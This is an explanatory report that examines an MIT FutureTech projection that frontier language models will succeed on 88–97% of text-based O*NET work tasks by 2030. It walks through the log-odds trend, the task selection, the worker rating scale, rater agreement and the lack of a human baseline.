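# Forecasting the share of text-based work tasks that AI could complete by 2030

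## The 2030 projection and the argument behind it

In July 2026 nine researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) projected how well artificial intelligence will do ordinary text-based work by 2030. They concluded that if recent trends persist, the best AI models of that year will complete most of the tasks in their study with a success rate of 88–97%. That range is for work of minimally sufficient quality, meaning good enough to use without edits. The range is 85–96% for work as good as an average worker's and 78–91% for superior work.

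The 88–97% range mainly reflects differences between tasks, not a margin of error around a single number. Tasks that models already did fairly well in 2024 end up near the top of the range, with those that started lower nearer the bottom.

The researchers belong to MIT FutureTech, which studies the causes and effects of progress in AI. Its director, Neil Thompson, told Lorica that the group has more than 100 members, about half of them computer scientists and half economists (*AI Is Coming for Tasks Before It Comes for Jobs*, 2026). The study's lead author, Matthias Mertens, also studies firm productivity and wages (Murray, *How will AI automation hit*). The study's design reflects that background, since the tasks come from a government database of occupations and the judges are people who have done the jobs.

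Mertens, Thompson and their co-authors call their projection of 88–97% an upper bound because it assumes that AI will keep improving at its recent pace. They give reasons to doubt that it will. For example, the computing power behind the best models has already grown by several orders of magnitude, and further growth may become too expensive.

The study began by asking whether AI capabilities improve suddenly. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026), which announced the first version in April, cited a prediction by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, that AI could surpass "almost all humans at almost everything" shortly after 2027. It also cited evidence from METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, that models can go from almost never succeeding to almost always succeeding within a few years. The MIT researchers call a sudden gain on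 a narrow set of tasks a "crashing wave" and broad, gradual gains a "rising tide", and they found far more evidence of the rising tide. The forecast depends on that finding, because one trend can describe all the tasks if they improve together, whereas a forecaster would have to date each jump if they improved separately and suddenly.

### Models, tasks and success rates

The models in question are large language models, which are programs that learn from a great deal of text to perform language tasks such as writing, translating and summarising. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes such a model as a network of connected processing units. During training, an algorithm runs through billions or trillions of examples and adjusts the strength of the connections when the model makes mistakes, so programmers do not write the rules by hand.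 Developers then refine the model further, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer. A user gives the finished model a prompt, such as a question or instructions, and the model generates an output.

Bengio and colleagues also distinguish a model from the system around it. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that joins several models to a chat window, web access and other software. The MIT forecast concerns models. The researchers sent written prompts to 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025 and collected written answers. To measure progress over time, they used only the frontier models, the best performers of each quarter. Models released since August 2025 therefore fall in the projected part of the forecast.

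The tasks come from O\*NET, the Occupational Information Network, which the US Department of Labor sponsors. O\*NET profiles more than 900 occupations and contains over 19,000 task statements. The department says the information comes mainly from ongoing surveys of workers in each occupation, with occupation experts providing some of it. Each task is one line in a job's description, such as "Prepare checks that itemize and total meal costs and sales taxes" for a waiter.

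Many such lines describe physical work, which a language model cannot do, so the MIT researchers kept only the text-based tasks. These are tasks that wholly or partly involve text and where a language model could plausibly save a worker some time. The results cover more than 6,000 of them.

A one-line description still doesn't give a model enough to work on, so the researchers used a language model to write task instances, which are concrete examples with the necessary details filled in. In the waiter's case, the restaurant's payment system has just gone down, and a party of five wants three separate checks. Food carries 8% tax and alcohol 10%. Appetizers are half price before six o'clock, the manager has waived the charge for the nachos, and one guest has a gift card. A worker would need about five minutes for this. Another instance, designing a nine-month leadership programme for a manufacturer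 with 1,200 employees on a budget of $150,000, would take a week. The time a human worker would need is called the task duration, and it matters a good deal to the forecast because models do somewhat worse on longer tasks.

People with experience in the occupation then judged the answers without knowing that AI had written them. In the restaurant example, one model charged $6 to each of the two checks that shared a plate of calamari, although the whole plate cost $6 at the happy-hour price. The worker who reviewed that answer noted factual errors. Another model correctly charged $3 to each check.

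Each answer received a score from 1 to 9, where 7 meant minimally sufficient work, 8 average work and 9 superior work. The success rate is the fraction of answers that score at or above a chosen threshold. Across all 41 models and about 60,000 ratings, 60% of answers scored at least 7. *We lead MIT’s FutureTech program on the economics of AI*, a commentary by Thompson (2026) and his colleague Damian Saccocio, reports a figure of about two-thirds for the most capable models.

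Thompson and Saccocio point out that a success rate of two-thirds can describe two different situations. The model may do some tasks well every time and others badly, or it may do any given task well only some of the time. The same ambiguity applies to the 2030 projection. Suppose a model succeeds 90% of the time on a hundred tasks. A firm might be able to give the model ninety of them and keep ten for its staff, if it can find out which ten. Or each of the hundred might go wrong one time in ten, and then somebody has to check them all.

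For related reasons, the success rate does not measure the share of jobs AI will replace, or even the share of tasks that employers will stop giving to people. Mertens told Murray that current rates do not imply that firms can or should automate that share of tasks today. The study's prompts gave the models all the information they needed, which somebody in an office has to gather first.

### Why the forecast uses log-odds

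On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, frontier models succeeded roughly 60% of the time in the spring of 2024 and a little over 70% of the time by the summer of 2025, a rise of about eight percentage points a year. The simplest forecast, a straight line, fails before 2030 because a success rate can't exceed 100%. The line would reach 100% in 2029 and 108% a year later.

Statisticians avoid this problem by drawing the line on a different scale. They start with the odds, the number of successes for each failure. If *p* is the success rate, the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*). The log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number:

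log-odds = ln( *p* / (1 − *p*) )

The log-odds of a success rate are the natural logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures. At 50% there is one success for each failure, so the log-odds are 0. At 73% there are about 2.7 successes for each failure, and the log-odds are about 1. At 95% there are 19, and the log-odds are about 3. Rates below 50% have negative log-odds, about −1 at 27%. The scale has no upper limit, so a line can keep rising on it while the success rate approaches 100% without reaching it.

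| Log-odds | Successes per failure | Success rate | Gain from one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | – |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% | 23 points |
| 2 | 7.4 | 88% | 15 points |
| 3 | 20 | 95% | 7 points |
| 4 | 55 | 98% | 3 points |

Each step in the table is the same size in log-odds and multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7. The gains in percentage points still shrink near the top, because fewer failures remain to be turned into successes. The steps from 88% to 95% and from 95% to 98% both remove more than half of the remaining failures, but the first removes seven out of twelve per hundred attempts, while the second removes three out of five.

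For small changes, the success rate rises by the gain in log-odds times *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the current success rate. This product is largest at 50% and falls towards zero at either end. The MIT researchers estimate that frontier models gain about 0.41 in log-odds a year, which adds about ten percentage points a year at a success rate of 50% and about two at 95%. This type of forecast therefore predicts fast progress through the middle of the range and slow progress near the top, even though the log-odds rise at a constant rate. The extrapolation that gives 88–97% by 2030 does not reach near-perfect success at average-worker quality until about 2035.

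The log-odds scale also explains why the projected range is so narrow. In the spring of 2024, the fitted success rates ran from 44% on the longest tasks in the data to 67% on the shortest, a gap of 23 points. Adding 2 to the log-odds of both, which is about five years of progress at the estimated pace, raises them to 85% and 94%. The gap shrinks to nine points even though the difference in log-odds stays the same. The narrowing is therefore partly a result of the arithmetic, and doesn't show that AI will have largely overcome its difficulty with long tasks. AI would still fail on the longest tasks more than twice as often as on the shortest.

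The earlier version of the projection used more than 17,000 evaluations and put success rates at roughly 80–95% by 2029, according to IBM's *AI's advance is steady, not sudden, study finds*. The July version uses more than three times as many evaluations and extends one year further, to 2030. Adding one year of growth at 0.41 log-odds raises 80–95% to about 86–97%. So the new data hardly changed the forecast, and most of the apparent rise between the two headlines comes from the extra year.

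### The forecast as an argument

The step from worker ratings collected in 2025 and 2026 to a claim about 2030 takes four premises. The MIT researchers do not lay them out in this form, but the projection needs all of them:

1. *Sampling:* the tasks in the study stand for text-based work.
2. *Rating:* a worker's score shows that the model completed the task at a given quality.
3. *Trend:* past progress has been a steady gain in log-odds, of the same size at every task duration.
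4. *Continuation:* that gain will go on at the same rate until 2030.

From these it follows that frontier models will complete most text-based tasks with success rates of about 88–97% by 2030, at minimally sufficient quality.

The researchers project what will happen "if recent trends persist", without asserting that they will. By calling the result an upper bound, they signal that they expect any change in the trend to be a weakening. Somebody could accept this conditional claim and still think that success rates in 2030 will be well below 88%. A journalist who reports that AI *will* do most text-based work successfully by 2030 drops the "if", and also has to defend the claim that the trends will persist.

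The premises would also affect the projection differently if they were false. If progress slows in 2027, the continuation premise is false, but the measurements up to 2025 still hold and the error would mainly be in the projected date. A false rating premise would be more serious. If workers approve answers that would cause trouble once somebody relied on them, the rising line reflects growing approval, and the amount of work that models actually complete could be lower at every date, including today. If the sampling premise is false, the percentages could be accurate for the tasks in the study but be weak evidence about text-based work that does not fit into a short written prompt.

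The trend premise is that the yearly gain in log-odds has been steady and that it has been equal for short and long tasks, as a rising tide implies. The average gain over all tasks could look steady even if long tasks had gained less than short ones, but the forecast for long tasks would then be too high.

Each premise needs its own kind of evidence, and the sections below test them in turn, starting with the choice of tasks.

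## Which tasks are counted, and what the percentage is a share of

The sampling premise is that the tasks in the MIT study represent text-based work in general. For that study, *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) started with 18,786 tasks in O\*NET and have so far published results for 6,648. They excluded about 7,000 tasks because a language model seemed unlikely to save workers much time on them, and nearly 4,900 are missing because no worker had rated them yet. They also changed many of the remaining tasks, since each had to fit into a short written prompt with a written answer.

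### From 18,786 tasks to 6,648

The researchers gave every task description to GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model, and asked how much time a worker of average expertise would save by using a text-only language model, with no loss of quality. They kept each task with an estimated saving of more than 10%, which left 11,768 tasks, or 62.6% of the total. The instructions to GPT-4 listed surgery and hands-on equipment repair as examples of work below the threshold. Scientific experiments could meet the threshold because a model can help document the protocol.

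The share of tasks that passed the screen varied widely by job family. In the first version of the study by Mertens and colleagues, 94% of tasks in computing and mathematics passed and 93% in business and finance, compared with 50% in personal care and 18% in construction and extraction.

A 10% saving is a low threshold, chosen to include tasks that are only partly textual. That is reasonable if the aim is to cover a lot of work, but it means a task can qualify even when most of it doesn't involve text. A model that handles the textual part well is then credited with the task.

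GPT-5, a later OpenAI model, then wrote six instances of each task. Each was supposed to describe one realistic situation in about 150 words, at a difficulty suited to an experienced worker. GPT-5 also checked that each instance covered a meaningful portion of the O\*NET task, that a model could complete it by producing text alone, and that the prompt contained all the necessary information. In the instructions' examples, a language model can draft an email invitation but not send it, and writing a procedure for helping home-care clients to eat covers too little of the task of helping them to bathe, eat and dress (at most 10%).

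When instances failed these checks, GPT-5 wrote new ones, for up to ten rounds per task. The researchers dropped 232 tasks that still had too few valid instances. The remaining 11,536 tasks, with 69,216 instances, formed the pool for the survey.

Before rating any answers, workers from the occupation judged whether each instance was realistic and representative of the task. If a worker thought it was not, the researchers replaced it. No task lost all six of its instances this way.

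| Stage | Tasks left | What decided it |
|---|---|---|
| O\*NET database | 18,786 | – |
| Saving of more than 10% | 11,768 | GPT-4's estimate |
| Enough valid instances | 11,536 | GPT-5's checks |
| Rated by July 2026 | 6,648 | Which workers had taken part |

The last step in the table reflects the survey's progress rather than a filter. The survey is still running, and by July 2026 it had reached 6,648 tasks, with 12,078 instances between them. These tasks are not a random sample of the pool, because a task is rated only when someone with experience of the job takes part. In the first version, Mertens and colleagues warned that the data probably over-represented occupations that are easy to survey. If occupations that are hard to survey are also harder to automate, the measured success rate is too high.

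So far there is little sign of this. Between April and July the number of tasks with results more than doubled, and the success rate across all models stayed at 60%. Job families with few ratings don't generally have low success rates either. Legal work has the lowest success rate, 50%, and only 600 of the roughly 60,000 ratings, but farming, construction and building maintenance also have very few ratings, and their success rates are 67–68%. The unrated 42% of the pool could still have a different success rate, but the difference would have to be large to move the average far.

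### What the selection leaves out

The researchers acknowledge that their method necessarily excludes some kinds of work. A self-contained prompt can't represent a task that depends on opening and editing files or navigating software. It also can't represent repeated exchanges with other people, unless somebody can condense them into a single description.

Many tasks of this kind are in the study anyway, in an altered form. One O\*NET task for teachers is to "Assist students who need extra help with their coursework outside of class." In the corresponding instance, a student with dyslexia has a literary essay due the next day, and the prompt asks for an outline of how the teacher will spend a 30-minute video call. A model can write a good outline, but the instance leaves out other parts of tutoring, such as noticing that the student has not understood an explanation and trying another one.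 Similarly, the task "Train people in computer system use" became a request to design a training session for 25 people, without having to teach it.

The sampling premise is therefore more believable for tasks that produce a document, such as an itemised restaurant bill or a shift schedule, because the instance is close to the real task. When the work consists of dealing with people or operating software, the instance mostly covers the planning, so a success rate of 93% in 2030 would apply mostly to the planning too.

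The study also limited the length of answers. The researchers told GPT-5 to write instances that somebody could answer well in three pages or less, so a task that always ends in a long report could be included only in a reduced form. The models that answered the instances had a tighter limit of 700 words, which the researchers set to lighten the raters' work. This limit applied even to the nine-month leadership programme, a week's work for a person.

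Mertens and colleagues concede that the limit may have hurt performance on tasks that need longer answers, but they conclude that it rarely mattered because 84% of answers ran to fewer than 600 words. This is weak evidence, because the limit can shorten answers that end up well below it. A model told to be brief may write 550 words where it would otherwise have written 3,000. The limit could lower the success rate, since a short answer may lack necessary detail, or raise it, since a short answer gives the model fewer opportunities to make mistakes than a longer one.

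The checks removed instances that no text-only model could complete, whatever its quality, but they did not limit the sample to tasks that language models do well. Of the answers to the remaining instances, 40% still fell short. However, the prompts remove steps that can go wrong in an office, such as finding the right spreadsheet, noticing that it is last year's, and asking a colleague what the client meant. The success rate should therefore be higher than it would be for the same tasks in an actual workplace.

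The researchers reply that they kept only instances that workers considered realistic and representative, and that they limit their conclusions to text-centred tasks where a language model could plausibly save time. The second reply is fair, and the researchers aren't responsible if readers apply the percentages more widely. The first only partly meets the objection. A waiter may well agree that the restaurant scene, with its broken payment system and shared calamari, is realistic, but on a real evening nobody supplies the prices, the tax rates and a list of who ate what in one tidy message.

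How much this matters depends on how often real tasks arrive incomplete, which the study did not measure. If a quarter of them did, and a model succeeded at half of those and 93% of the rest, its overall success rate would be 82%. These numbers are invented, and tests that give AI systems files and software to work with are a better guide to the size of the gap.

The selection also leaves out some tasks that AI can help with. GPT-4 estimated the time savings from a text-only model, a model with access to other software, and a model that handles images and sound, but the researchers used only the text-only estimate to choose tasks. A task where AI helps by inspecting a photograph or querying a company database would therefore be missing, unless a text-only model also saved enough time. So the study may overstate how well AI does the tasks it includes and also include too few tasks.

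### Exposure and measured success

Most earlier estimates of how much work AI could affect were estimates of *exposure*. A task is exposed if an economist, a worker or a language model judges that AI could help with it. No one has to test an AI on the task.

The best-known example is *GPTs are GPTs* by Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), published in *Science* in 2024. They counted a task as directly exposed if a language model in a chat window could at least halve the time it takes, at equal quality. A separate category covered tasks that would need additional software built on top of the model to save that much time. They set the threshold as high as 50% because they expected real savings to be somewhat smaller than the estimates.

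Both people and GPT-4 labelled the tasks, and they agreed about direct exposure in roughly 81% of cases. When the researchers reworded GPT-4's instructions, 91% of its labels stayed the same.

The MIT study's initial screen is the same type of exposure measure, with a threshold of 10% instead of 50%. The 62.6% figure is therefore GPT-4's judgement about where AI could help. The 60% success rate is measured from workers' ratings of answers that models wrote, and it is an average over the tasks that passed the screen.

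*Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) criticises exposure scores of this kind as black boxes, because the judge gives a whole task a single score and nobody else can see how it was reached. Taking customers' orders, for example, includes adding up prices, which a language model can do, and other steps that it may not be able to do. A good score has to account for all of them. This criticism has limited force against the MIT forecast. If GPT-4 misjudged some tasks, the 88–97% applies to a slightly different set of tasks than intended, but the workers' ratings of the answers are unaffected.

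Newspapers have widely repeated an exposure figure from a different group at MIT, working with Oak Ridge National Laboratory. In *The Iceberg Index*, Chopra, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025) estimated that AI systems can technically perform skills worth 11.7% of US wages, or about $1.2 trillion. They catalogued more than 13,000 AI tools and matched them to over 32,000 skills in 923 occupations. They counted a skill as automatable if tools exist that a language model can use to perform the relevant tasks, then weighted the skills by importance, prevalence and wages.

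This procedure does not measure the quality of the finished work, and Chopra and colleagues point out that testing models on individual tasks is a different exercise. They also assume that a skill AI has shown in one occupation carries over to others, which they say makes the figure an upper bound on exposure. Their comparison with actual use of AI supports the figure only indirectly. They sorted US states into three groups by how much people there use Anthropic's Claude, then again by their own index, and 69% of states landed in the same group both times. But this comparison used a narrower version of the index, which covers only technology occupations and comes to 2.2% of wages, so it did not test the much larger remainder in administration, finance and professional services.

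Chopra and colleagues say that the index does not predict job losses. The *Fortune* article *MIT report* (Smith, 2025) includes this caveat, but further down, below a headline saying that AI "can already replace nearly 12% of the U.S. workforce". The headline presents a share of wages as a share of workers, and the existence of suitable tools as an ability to replace people.

The share of exposed tasks also depends on where the work takes place. *Global Automation Atlas* (Garg, Crosta and Baier, 2026) used a language model to classify 18,797 O\*NET tasks for each of 124 countries. A task counted as exposed if existing technology, including robots and ordinary software as well as AI, could feasibly take over a non-trivial share of the labour. The exposed share was 3.3% in South Sudan and 61.6% in China. In low-income countries, 43% of the classifications would change from unexposed to exposed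 if the model assumed American conditions. The MIT study surveyed only workers in the United States, so its results are about American work.

| Figure | Share of what | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 62.6% (Mertens and colleagues) | O\*NET tasks | GPT-4's estimate that a language model saves over 10% of the time |
| 60% (Mertens and colleagues) | Answers to instances of text-based tasks | Workers' ratings |
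| 11.7% (Chopra and colleagues) | US wages | Existence of AI tools for a skill |
| 3.3–61.6% (Garg and colleagues) | O\*NET tasks, by country | A language model's judgement of what is feasible there |

These percentages measure different things, so they don't contradict one another. The 62.6% is the share of O\*NET tasks where a language model would save time. The range of 3.3–61.6% is also for O\*NET tasks, but it gives the share that any existing technology could feasibly take over under each country's conditions. Only the 60% measures how often AI produced acceptable work.

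### Average success and reliable tasks

The MIT projection is an average success rate, so a figure of 93%, near the middle of the projected range, means that the average attempt at a text-based task would have a 93% chance of success. The sentence "AI will complete 93% of text-based tasks" is ambiguous, because it could also mean that AI will do 93% of tasks reliably and fail at the rest, or that AI will be able to do 93% of the work, counted in hours or wages.

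As Thompson and Saccocio pointed out, an average doesn't show how many tasks a model does reliably. For example, the current average of 60% could mean that a model always succeeds at six tasks in ten and always fails at the other four, or that it succeeds at each task 60% of the time.

The MIT data can't show which description fits a given task, because about four-fifths of the tasks have two instances and the others have one. A model with a 60% chance of success on each attempt passes two in a row 36% of the time, and its record then looks the same as that of a model that never fails. To be 95% confident that a model succeeds at a task at least nine times in ten, a tester would need to see 29 successes in a row.

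The pairs of instances could still, in principle, reveal the general pattern. If most tasks were either always easy or always hard for a model, its two results would nearly always agree, whereas with a 60% chance on every task they would agree only 52% of the time. But each instance went to just five of the 41 models, so, assuming an even spread, any one model answered both instances for only about 80 tasks. Only one worker rated each instance, so two results may also differ because one worker was stricter.

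The width of the projected range doesn't show how much success rates vary between individual tasks. The fitted success rate depends only on the length of the task and the release date of the model, so two tasks that both take three hours get the same projection, even if one is trivial for models and the other impossible. A projection of 88–97% for tasks of different lengths is therefore compatible with a 50% success rate on many individual tasks.

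Averages also mislead when one piece of work contains several tasks. Suppose a project consists of ten tasks, the model has a 93% chance of success at each, and its failures are independent. The chance that all ten succeed is 0.93^10, or about 48%.

| Success rate per task | Chance that all ten succeed |
|---|---|
| 88% | 28% |
| 93% | 48% |
| 97% | 74% |
| 99.3% | 93% |

For a project of ten consecutive tasks with nobody checking the work along the way, the nine-point gap between the ends of the projected range becomes a 46-point gap in the project's success rate. For the project to succeed 93% of the time, each task would have to succeed 99.3% of the time. These figures assume that tasks fail independently, which is a strong assumption. If a model fails mainly on unusual projects, its failures will cluster there, and more projects will have none. A person who checks each step before the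 next one begins can also stop an error from spreading.

### From tasks to working time

Economists care most about the share of all work that AI could do, and 93% is clearly too high for that. The projection covers only text-based tasks, which were 62.6% of the O\*NET list. If AI succeeded at 93% of those and none of the others, it would succeed at about 58% of all tasks. This rough calculation treats partly textual tasks as wholly textual and counts every task equally, although workers may spend half the day on one and an hour a year on another.

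The percentage can differ greatly depending on whether tasks are weighted equally or by the time they take. By the method of Eloundou and colleagues, 44% of a massage therapist's tasks are exposed to AI, including drawing up treatment plans, keeping records and referring clients to other therapists. *Estimating Time Spent on Work Tasks* (Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) estimates that such tasks take up only 16% of a therapist's working time, since therapists spend most of the day giving massages. If AI succeeded at 93% of attempts at these tasks, it would be doing 41% of the job by number of tasks and 15% by hours.

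To weight by time, one needs to know how often workers do each task and how long it takes on each occasion. The share of working time that goes to task *i* is

time share of *i* = *f*ᵢ*d*ᵢ / (*f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*d*ₙ)

where *f* is the frequency of a task, *d* is its duration on one occasion, and *n* is the number of tasks in the job. Both quantities matter. A waiter who spends five minutes on each of 40 bills in an eight-hour shift spends about 40% of the shift on bills. A training specialist who designs one leadership programme a year, and takes a week over it, spends about 2% of the year on that. (The frequencies are made up, but the durations come from the MIT study.) In the study's success rate, an instance of the bill counts exactly as much as an instance of the programme.

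O\*NET has surveyed workers about how often they do each task, with seven possible answers from "yearly or less" to "hourly or more", but it does not record how long a task takes. Earlier researchers therefore used substitutes. Eloundou and colleagues gave a weight of 1 to tasks that O\*NET classes as core to the occupation and 0.5 to supplementary ones. These weights reflect a task's importance, which can differ from the time spent on it. Barbers, for example, rate both sterilising their instruments and cutting hair as highly important, but presumably spend far longer cutting hair.

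Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues estimated the missing durations by having a language model compare pairs of tasks and pick the one that takes longer on a single occasion. They then calculated durations that fit these rankings and add up to a normal working day when multiplied by the task frequencies. The estimates cover nearly 18,000 tasks. They checked them against data from workers in several occupations, but for most tasks the durations still depend on the language model's comparisons. The method also assumes that how often people do a task is unrelated to how long it takes them each time.

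Weighting tasks by time lowers the exposed share for most occupations, such as massage therapists, but raises it for the most exposed ones, because analysis, research and writing are highly exposed and take a lot of time. Of the 25 occupations ranked most exposed under the usual task weights, 11 drop off the list, and analytical jobs tend to replace clerical ones. So the 58% above could be too high for a typical job and too low for a financial analyst's.

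Weighting tasks by hours or wages would probably also lower the success rate within text-based work. Half of the instances in the MIT study take a person 2.75 hours or less, but the mean is 10.6 hours, so the shorter half contains at most 13% of the total hours. A success rate per hour of work would therefore depend mainly on the long instances, where models do somewhat worse. Weighting by wages would lower the rate because success rates are 50–56% in law, management, computing and engineering, which mostly pay better than food preparation, personal care and healthcare support, where the rates are 65–68%.

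The MIT researchers asked workers in their survey how long each instance of a task would take and how often the task comes up in their job. By combining those answers with the number of workers in each occupation and their pay, researchers could turn the success rates into a share of the hours or wages that go to the text-based tasks in the survey. A share of all work would require the same information about the 7,000 tasks that GPT-4 screened out, which the survey did not cover.

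## What counts as completing a task at a given quality

The rating premise is that a worker's score shows whether a model completed the task at a given quality. Nobody in the MIT study put the answers to use. Workers instead estimated how a hypothetical manager would view each one. Mertens and colleagues gave the workers this scale:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | Not useful; start again from scratch |
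| 2 | Not useful; almost everything has to change |
| 3 | Not useful; most elements have to change |
| 4 | Useful after major edits |
| 5 | Useful after moderate edits |
| 6 | Useful after minor edits |
| 7 | Useful as it is; minimally sufficient |
| 8 | Useful as it is; average quality |
| 9 | Useful as it is; superior quality |

Across all 41 models, 60% of answers scored at least 7, 49.7% scored at least 8, and 27% scored 9, so only about 10% scored exactly 7. The rater judged five out of six answers that passed the lowest threshold, 7, to be at least as good as an average worker's. Press coverage of the April version sometimes missed this, although the scores in April had much the same distribution. *MIT created duplicate AI workers to tackle thousands of different tasks* (Bove, 2026), an article in *Fortune*, compared the models to a disenchanted intern who meets minimum standards and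 struggles to do better.

The success rate also counts a 6 as a failure, the same as a 1. In the April data, about 90% of answers scored 4 or more, so most of the failures were drafts that a worker could have made usable by editing. A success rate of 60% therefore understates how often the model helps someone who plans to edit its answers, but it is the relevant figure for a firm that wants to use them unedited.

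### The line between a 6 and a 7

In one task instance, a hotel manager has to write a weekend staff schedule. The hotel has 150 rooms and 14 housekeepers, two of whom have called in sick for Saturday. A trainee has to work alongside someone experienced, clean linen will not arrive until ten on Saturday, one of the lifts is out of order, and there is a wedding that evening. The schedule may use at most 760 hours of labour. No shift may exceed ten hours, and everyone needs 12 hours of rest between shifts.

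Mertens and colleagues print a bad answer and a good one, without their scores. The bad answer gives the number of staff on each shift and includes a claim that the schedule stays within the labour budget, but gives no total for the hours. The worker who rated it found it confusing and thought it missed steps. The claim is true, since the shifts add up to about 400 hours, but the manager would have to do that sum and would still not know who works when. The good answer gives placeholder names to everyone except the room attendants, lists the hours for every shift and gives a correct total of 514 hours.

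On this scale, a 6 is a schedule that the manager could post after a small correction, a 7 is usable as it stands but unimpressive, and a 9 is better than an average manager would have written. The good answer looks closer to a 9, but it contains a mistake. A note at the top lists the runner, who helps guests while the lift is broken, as on call from nine to five every day, but Saturday's table lists the same person as working from eight to four. A rater who notices might consider this a minor edit and give the answer a 6, which counts as a failure. Another might overlook it, or not care, and give a 9, which counts as superior work.

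The request to design a computer training session also asks for a quick-reference guide and a short quiz. In the answer that the researchers present as good, the trainer is to send out links to both, but the model has written neither, so somebody would have to write them before the session. Whether the model completed the task depends on whether the task was to plan the training or to prepare it, and the score doesn't show which the rater had in mind.

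### The raters

Mertens and colleagues recruit their raters through Prolific, an online platform where people take part in studies for pay. Participants must live in the United States, have an approval rating of at least 75% and have worked in the occupation for at least six months. For the April version, the experience requirement ruled out 21% of the people who tried to take the survey. Each participant chooses a task from a list for their occupation and scores five models' answers to the same instance of that task. The researchers then ask participants whether they had enough information to judge the answers, and drop anyone who does not agree that they did.

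The researchers also exclude people who fail more than one of four attention checks, rush through the pages, give implausible task durations, contradict themselves or hardly vary their scores. They excluded about 35% of the data they had collected for the April version, which suggests that the checks work but also that many participants gave unreliable answers. The checks also have to catch people who have never done the job they claim to have done. The researchers could verify some participants' work experience directly, and those participants' responses did not differ meaningfully from the responses of people who had only passed the other checks.

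One of these filters could become a problem as models improve. A worker who thinks all five answers are fine will give them similar scores, as an inattentive worker does, so the two will become harder to tell apart.

Raters in the survey also have to guess whether a manager would consider the work good enough, but somebody six months into an occupation may never have had to make that judgment about a colleague's work.

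Until 4 February 2026, participants saw the five answers in a fixed order, which could favour some models over others if people become stricter or more lenient as they read. The researchers then switched to a random order. The April version included 12,930 ratings from before the switch and 4,275 from after. For tasks of two and a half hours, the fitted success rate was 60% with the fixed order and 61% with the random one. The difference was larger for long tasks. With the fixed order, success fell from 69% on ten-minute tasks to 50% on 40-hour tasks, and with the random order it fell from 67% to 55%. This difference could still be due to chance. When the researchers corrected the older ratings for the position of each answer, the overall estimates barely changed.

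### Success by job family

At the minimally sufficient threshold, success rates range from 49.8% in legal work to 69.0% in installation, maintenance and repair. Axios's *MIT study challenges AI job apocalypse narrative* attributed the low legal rate to the need for precision, judgement and strategic guidance, and the high maintenance rate to AI's usefulness for the administrative side of manual work, such as troubleshooting and documentation.

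This is plausible, but the study did not test it, and it fits other occupations badly. Healthcare practitioners also need precision and judgement, and in April the success rate on their tasks was 66%. Perhaps lawyers are stricter raters, and send back a contract for minor edits when someone from another trade might have accepted it. Lawyers rate only legal work and mechanics rate only repairs, so the data do not show whether a low score comes from a hard task or a strict rater.

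Some of the spread is also due to chance. The legal figure is based on only about 120 instances, and its margin of error is between four and nine percentage points, depending on how similar one worker's five scores tend to be. In April, when there were fewer ratings, the range across job families was wider, from 47% to 73%, as one would expect if small samples exaggerated the extremes.

### The missing human baseline

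Mertens and colleagues did not have workers rate human-written answers on the same scale, so nobody knows what success rate a competent worker would get. It would probably be below 100%, because people also misread instructions, make arithmetic mistakes and hand in work that a manager sends back.

What the projection means depends heavily on how often experienced workers would score at least 7 on these instances. If they would do so 75% of the time, the frontier models of summer 2025, which succeeded a little over 70% of the time on typical tasks, were almost as good as people, and a model with a 93% success rate in 2030 would be far better. If workers would succeed 98% of the time, that 2030 model would still fail more than three times as often as they do.

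The scale allows an indirect comparison with people, because an 8 stands for the quality of an average worker. If raters took that label literally, about half of all human work might fall below it, and the models' 49.7% would put them roughly level with people. However, the raters had no average worker's answer for reference. They compared each answer with their memory or idea of their colleagues' work, and they may have remembered that work as better or worse than it was.

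Human baselines are often poor even when researchers collect them. *Model Evaluations Need Rigorous and Transparent Human Baselines* (Wei et al.) reviewed 113 human baselines and concluded that current methods are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to reliably measure differences between people and models.

A human baseline for the MIT study would be expensive but feasible. An instance takes a person 10.6 hours on average, so human answers to 400 randomly chosen instances would take about 4,200 hours, or roughly two years of one person's full-time work. Those answers would be enough to estimate the human success rate to within about five percentage points. The workers would need the same conditions as the models, including the 700-word limit and no chance to ask questions. The raters would also have to see human and AI answers mixed together without knowing which was which,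 much as graders in OpenAI's test *GDPval* (2025) choose between a model's work and a professional's.

### How far experts agree

Only one worker scored the answers to each instance, so the MIT data do not show how often a second worker would have agreed. Other studies give some idea. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), physicians judged whether the answers of five AI models were correct. Pairs of physicians agreed on 80–89% of answers, depending on the model. Since two people will sometimes agree by luck, researchers usually also report Cohen's kappa, which removes the agreement expected from chance:

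κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The physicians averaged 0.61.

Suppose the MIT raters' kappa of 0.61 also held for judging whether an answer deserves at least a 7. Two raters who each pass 60% of answers at random agree 52% of the time, because both pass an answer in 36% of cases and both fail it in 16%. With a kappa of 0.61, they would agree about 81% of the time. For nearly one answer in five, success or failure would therefore depend on which of the two workers rated it.

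The true figure may well be higher, because clinical correctness is probably easier to agree on than the merits of a leadership programme. In *MATRI* (2026), health experts rated an AI assistant's advice on maternal health. Their weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that counts near misses as partial agreement, was 0.45 for correctness and only 0.14 for the quality of communication. In *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026), experts who scored conversations for skill in project management and conflict resolution reached kappas of 0.45–0.64, even after several rounds of practice in scoring alike.

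Raters also find it harder to agree on a finer scale. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of translation, describes exact agreement on a five-point scale as inherently low. The MIT scale has nine points, and its main threshold falls between two neighbouring points, so raters who differ by only one point can disagree about success.

Differences between raters affect the headline average less than they affect individual ratings. If strict and lenient raters are equally common, their differences largely cancel out over 60,000 ratings. *M-GATE* shows the effect of averaging on a small scale. The correlation between a single AI judge and a single human rater was about 0.65, but between the average of three AI judges and the average of three people it was 0.78.

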